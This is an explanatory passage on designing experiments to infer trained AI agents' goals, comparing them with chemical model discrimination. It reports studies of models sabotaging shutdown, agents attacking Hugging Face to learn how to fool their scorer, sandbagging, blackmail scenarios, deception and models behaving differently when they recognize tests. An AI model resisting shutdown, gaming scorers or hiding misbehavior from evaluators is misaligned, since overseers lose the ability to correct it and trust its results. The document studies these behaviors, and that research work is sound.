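Other methods use the exact information gain, and some question the designer instead of testing the agent. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues show the designer a few reward functions and ask which would produce the best behavior. They choose the set of functions with the largest expected information gain. Because there was a finite list of answers and a million candidate rewards, they could compute this gain without simulating answers.

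In one example, a program buys plane tickets for a designer named Alice. She prefers a $7 nonstop flight, and her reward function selects it in training. The function omits her dislike of overnight flights, so the program later buys one. Asking her to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight reveals the omission, which asking only for her favorite flight would never do. In simulations with up to 20 questions each, the selected questions did substantially better than random ones, and their advantage grew as less uncertainty remained. The answers came from a simulated designer, and a real one might not know or report the preference as reliably.

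*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses the same measure to propose the environment in which the designer's next attempt at a reward function should reveal the most. It looks only one step ahead to keep the computation manageable, a kind of shortcut Chernoff cautioned about.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximizing information gain differs from seeking unpredictable behavior. They compared information gain with several simpler rules for choosing where a simulated expert should start in a small grid. One rule selected the squares where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. The grid included a "jail" square that the expert could never leave, so all its actions there were equally good and it chose among them at random. The rule selected the jail every time, which revealed nothing about the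 expert's goal. Information gain did better than all the simpler rules, including random choice.

In test 1 for the CoinRun agent, the two outcomes are equally likely when averaged over the candidate goals, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. A test in which the agent takes the coin half the time under either goal has the same entropy, but its expected gain is zero. A rule that scores tests by how unpredictable the agent's behavior is would therefore rate the two equally.

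In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues distinguish learning a reward from learning enough to act well. To do the second, they score a starting point by how much it should reveal about whether the current policy makes serious mistakes. Once the experimenter knows that one action is better than another, finding out by how much no longer raises the score. Likewise, an experimenter who wants to predict an agent's behavior in use needn't separate two candidate goals that differ only in situations the agent will never meet.

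Some methods don't average over the possible answers. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the observation whose worst-case information gain is largest. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects the environment in which a policy based on the current best guess of the reward would lose the most if other plausible rewards were true.

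In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with others, including the second of these. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then selects those that should add the most information about poorly determined parts of the reward. The version they tested uses a determinant, and in a simple special case they relate it to the determinant criterion for estimating constants. Because the method estimates the weights in one general reward function rather than choosing from a list of goals, it is closer to Box and Lucas's problem than to Box and Hill's.

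In a set of 100 random mazes, selecting every maze by information did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The version that began by cycling caught up after about 60. The selected mazes often had no reachable goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally. An experimenter choosing by intuition would probably have discarded such mazes as useless.

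Active selection doesn't always help, though. Villin and colleagues also built sets of ten environments. When all ten revealed the same information, every method did about equally well, and when they were all about equally different, active selection nearly matched cycling through them. Active selection had the largest advantage when some environments were redundant and others unusual. After 100 demonstrations from such a set, the worst loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.126 with active selection, 0.165 with the 2022 method and 0.196 with cycling.

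Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's β is known. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantees still hold with an additional error. A missing feature could be a more serious problem. For example, a reward based only on whether the agent had the coin could not represent the goal "go right", however well the experimenter chose the levels.

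## What does not carry over from reactions to trained agents?

The design criteria assume that one model on a fixed list is true, that every model makes definite predictions, and that the system under study stays the same between runs. These assumptions are never entirely safe for a reaction, and recent attempts to explain agents' behavior show why they are much less safe for a trained agent. In the investigations described here, the investigators chose their tests by judgment and do not appear to have used either the Box–Hill or the Buzzi-Ferraris–Forzatti criterion.

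### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI models, reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. One explanation was that the models valued their own survival. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested the simpler explanation that the instructions conflicted. The instructions told the model to finish the problems, and some versions also told it to accept shutdown, without making clear which mattered more.

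The team put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model requested one problem at a time, and the third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. An episode counted as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. The table gives the results of 1,000 episodes in each condition and the results expected under each explanation.

| Condition | If the model values survival | If the instructions conflict | Compliance |
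|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Resistance | Resistance | 7% |
| Advance instruction to accept shutdown | Resistance | Some resistance | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority | Some resistance | No resistance | 100% |
| Same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | More resistance | No resistance | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | Some resistance | No resistance | 100% |

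Both explanations predict resistance when the instructions leave the priority unclear, so those conditions hardly distinguish between them. The other three conditions do, and all three results favor the explanation based on conflicting instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these three conditions.

The results count more against a strong self-preservation drive than a weak one. The chance of 1,000 compliant episodes in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁶ if the drive made the model resist in 10% of episodes, but 37% if it made the model resist in 0.1%. Google DeepMind accordingly concedes that the results are compatible with a mild preference for survival.

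Palisade's results were less clear-cut. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message, and neither explanation obviously predicts this difference.

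A commenter on Google DeepMind's post proposed a third explanation. The model may work out that being shut down would stop it from finishing the task, and resist for that reason unless an explicit instruction outweighs it. This explanation and the conflicting-instructions explanation predict the same results in all five conditions, including full compliance once the task is finished. They differ on other kinds of unwanted behavior, which the commenter expects the same reasoning to produce when no instruction forbids them. These experiments didn't test that.

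### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, but agents had found a way to generate the answers days before the attack. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to go further.

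An AI classifier gave similar results for 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled the primary motive as understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR cautions that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't check the classifications in detail.

METR also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. This is evidence against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. Some described the choice as altruistic, but some also thought they had almost no chance of succeeding anyway, so they had little to lose. One researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which could also explain the behavior.

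An experimenter could try to distinguish between these explanations by asking for the same sacrifice from an agent with a good chance of success. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR couldn't run such a test and had to work from existing records. Stewart and colleagues also worked from existing records, but a chemist could still repeat the hydrogenation reaction they studied.

### Several motives at once

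Posterior probabilities make sense only if exactly one of the listed models is true. METR's classifier assigned each agent an average of 3.7 motives. Ninety-seven of the 100 agents showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Assuming that each agent had one true motive would misdescribe most of them.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, measured how several motives combined in one model. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight language model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files revealed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. When they replaced the whole file revealing this with mundane content, the warnings stopped.

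Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%. Removing either legal concerns or the risk to investors reduced it by about 10 percentage points, and the rate fell to about 3% only when the experimenters removed several factors together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other motives were removed. Testing one factor at a time would therefore have missed the effect of the country.

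The model's behavior also depended on who would receive the email. It added a warning in 88% of runs for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for a landlord. A model driven by ethics alone should have warned the regulator at least as readily as the board. The rates followed the recipient's financial exposure more closely.

Chemistry has a milder form of this problem. Two mechanisms can operate on the same catalyst, and the total rate is then roughly the sum of their separate rates. The investigator can add this combined rate law to the list of models. With agents, the same approach makes the list unmanageable. Aditya and Gerson listed five possible motives, which can be present or absent in 32 combinations, before allowing for their strengths or for the recipient.

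The list of candidate goals is also harder to complete than a list of reaction mechanisms. The same investigators wrote earlier behavior into the history of another model, DeepSeek R1, and traced a case of deception to its tendency to stay consistent with that behavior. Few people would have listed that tendency as a candidate goal. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found AI models acting to preserve one another and left several explanations open, including patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents. Chemists can miss a mechanism too, but conservation of mass and the known behavior of similar compounds limit the mechanisms they have to consider.

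### Goals that no test can separate

Some reward functions predict the same behavior in every environment. Suppose an agent receives a reward R(s, s′) when it moves from state s to state s′, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. Let Φ assign any number to each state, and define a second reward function:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Researchers call this change *potential-based shaping*. Along any path, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it one step later. For an agent that acts indefinitely, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same for every path from s₀, so the best action doesn't change. The Boltzmann rule's probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on differences in value between actions.

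For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for a server room and 0 everywhere else. The second reward function then adds 9 for entering the room, subtracts 1 for each step spent there and subtracts 10 for leaving. With discounting, these additions cancel out. Entering and then leaving on the next step adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and staying forever adds 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. So although the reward function looks like that of an agent that wants to get into the server room, the agent behaves exactly as it would without the additions, and every test has an expected information gain of zero.

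Moving the walls or the server room doesn't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's proof about different environments doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and this reward also depends on the next state.

Kinetic models can be practically indistinguishable too, and rate measurements alone can never separate some constants. In the Eley–Rideal law, the rate constant k and the number of surface sites S appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other changes no predicted rate. A chemist can resolve this by counting the sites with another method, but two reward functions that predict the same behavior may not correspond to any physical difference inside the agent.

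The choice between the two reward functions can still matter if γ changes. If further training lowered γ to 0.5 but left the rewards unchanged, entering and leaving the server room would add 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the two functions would no longer predict the same behavior.

### Failure without a different goal

In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini sometimes issued no command after the shutdown warning because it mistakenly thought this was how to accept shutdown. The strict measure counted this as non-compliance, even though the model was trying to comply. To prevent this misunderstanding, the clarified instructions also told it to keep requesting problems.

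Lack of skill can also make an argument about motives look stronger than it is. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The prompts set a limit on the model's accuracy, and the paper argues that the models were protecting their capabilities rather than following instructions. One piece of evidence is that GPT-4o-mini often declared that it would do badly on a general-knowledge test but then didn't. The paper reasons that a model following instructions would comply equally on easy and hard tasks. But whatever its motive, a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if it knows that answer, so both explanations predict the failure.

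In another result from the paper, the models' scores didn't change when the prompt warned that accuracy above 50% would trigger "unlearning". The paper treats the warning as an instruction that the models ignored. But a model trying to protect its capabilities would have had a reason to do badly there too, so this result may even favor the explanation that the paper rejects.

The paper also reports that 99.3% of sandbagging responses included reasoning about self-preservation. Such reasoning doesn't always affect what a model does. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how much different kinds of statement in models' reasoning influenced their decisions in scenarios where they sometimes resorted to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation shifted the distribution of decisions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, less than statements that laid out a plan.

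A slow reaction rate can be misleading in a similar way, because the surface reaction may be limited by how slowly gas reaches the catalyst. Chemists can check for this by using smaller catalyst particles. The comparable check for sandbagging is to tell the model plainly to score below 10%, with no threat to its capabilities. If it can't, its failure to do so elsewhere is weak evidence about its motives.

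### Why a thousand runs can count as one

Google DeepMind ran 1,000 episodes in each condition, which measured compliance with one wording very precisely but gave much less information about compliance with clear instructions in general, as the weaker results with Palisade's wording showed.

Suppose a model complies with a certain kind of instruction 80% of the time on average, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A thousand runs of one wording would estimate the average with a standard error of 10 points, almost all of it due to the choice of wording. Ten runs of each of ten wordings, 100 runs in all, would reduce the standard error to 5 points. Treating the thousand runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points, which would lead to far too much confidence in any conclusion.

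Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, guards against this by treating the question as the independent unit. For two of his sets of tests, he wrote 30 questions and six paraphrases of each, which gives 180 prompts but only 30 independent units. Using an AI model to judge the answers adds further shared error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounted for variation in the judge and in the wording of prompts. In his applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

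Using several AI evaluators may not help if they resemble one another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the evaluators Anthropic used to assess that model came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. METR had a more serious version of this problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the Hugging Face records, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the analysis often adopted the attackers' perspective uncritically.

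Runs on one batch of catalyst also share that batch's peculiarities, but a chemist can prepare a new batch. The equivalent for an agent is retraining from a different random start, which can be very expensive. Retraining is necessary only for learning what a training method tends to produce. An experimenter studying one particular agent needs to test it in more varied situations instead.

### Agents that recognize a test

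A reaction proceeds the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but a trained agent may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve language models could tell tests from actual use. Each model read transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from actual use, and answered short questions about where each one came from. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from actual use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

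This shows what models can do when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise separates recognizing a test from saying so and from acting on that recognition.

The evidence about behavior is mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between keeping an existing AI system and replacing it. When the prompt included a notice that the test assessed self-preservation, the rate of self-preserving answers fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in a Qwen model that reasons before answering, but rose slightly, from 76.6% to 78.7%, in a Qwen model that doesn't.

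*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that also disagree. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that statements about being tested had little causal effect on the behavior of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehavior.

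Part of the disagreement may come from different kinds of test recognition. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that infers what the test is measuring. Only the second has the information it needs to improve its result. In their email experiment, runs in which the model mentioned a possible test produced warnings at nearly the same rate as the others. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning treated the warning as part of a puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance instruction and in 89% of those with one. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve the puzzle.

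Researchers can also suppress a model's internal representations of being in a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that doing so modestly increased that model's cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may spot misuse partly by asking whether a situation is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports some signs of test recognition with "only modest behavioral effects".

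Even occasional recognition of tests matters if an experimenter wants to rule out an agent that behaves well only in tests. Suppose a well-behaved agent does something harmful in 1% of runs. A deceptive agent does so in 50% of runs when it doesn't recognize a test, and in 1% when it does. If both agents are equally probable and the deceptive one never recognizes a test, the expected information gain from one run is 0.19 nats. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the gain falls to 0.01 nats.

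Suppose that 20 runs pass without harm. An experimenter who ignores recognition will calculate odds of more than 800,000 to 1 in favor of the well-behaved agent. If the agent recognizes the test in 90% of runs, the correct odds are only 2.8 to 1. If it recognized every test, no number of runs would help distinguish the two candidates.

Measurement can disturb a reaction too, as when a temperature probe conducts heat away from the catalyst. The size of that effect depends on the probe, so the chemist can estimate it by using a smaller one. An agent, however, may respond to any cue that distinguishes the test from real use, and the experimenter may not know what the cues are.

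### Cheap runs and vague predictions

When Box and Hill published their criterion in 1967, each run meant laboratory work, so it made sense to do a lot of calculation to save a few runs. With a language model, a thousand runs may be easy, while turning a phrase such as "values its own survival" into probabilities is hard. The criterion then saves little, because running a test can take less effort than working out what each explanation predicts.

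Much of the work is in building the test. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives or accidental hints can produce behavior that looks interesting but provides no evidence about motives, and that good environments take a lot of time and effort to make. Interpreting the results can be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days to analyze the Hugging Face records.

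Chemists also sometimes find that computing the predictions takes longer than running the experiment would, as in the case Olofsson and colleagues described. But the rate laws in that case were at least precise enough to compute predictions from.

### Retraining between tests

Pooling old and new data in the sequential loop assumes that both come from the same system. Kaplan notes that companies update AI models without changing their names. He cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. An experimenter who pooled those results would be fitting one set of goals to two different agents.

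A catalyst that loses activity causes a similar problem, but repeating a run at a standard setting usually reveals it. Kaplan's experiments show why a standard test may not be enough for an agent. He trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, even one trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved indistinguishably from one trained only on correct advice. When he switched the reasoning off, the copies' behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share increased.

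The change also affected some kinds of behavior much more than others, and a single overall score would not have shown it. To find out whether an agent has changed, an experimenter therefore has to repeat several different tests, with reasoning both on and off.
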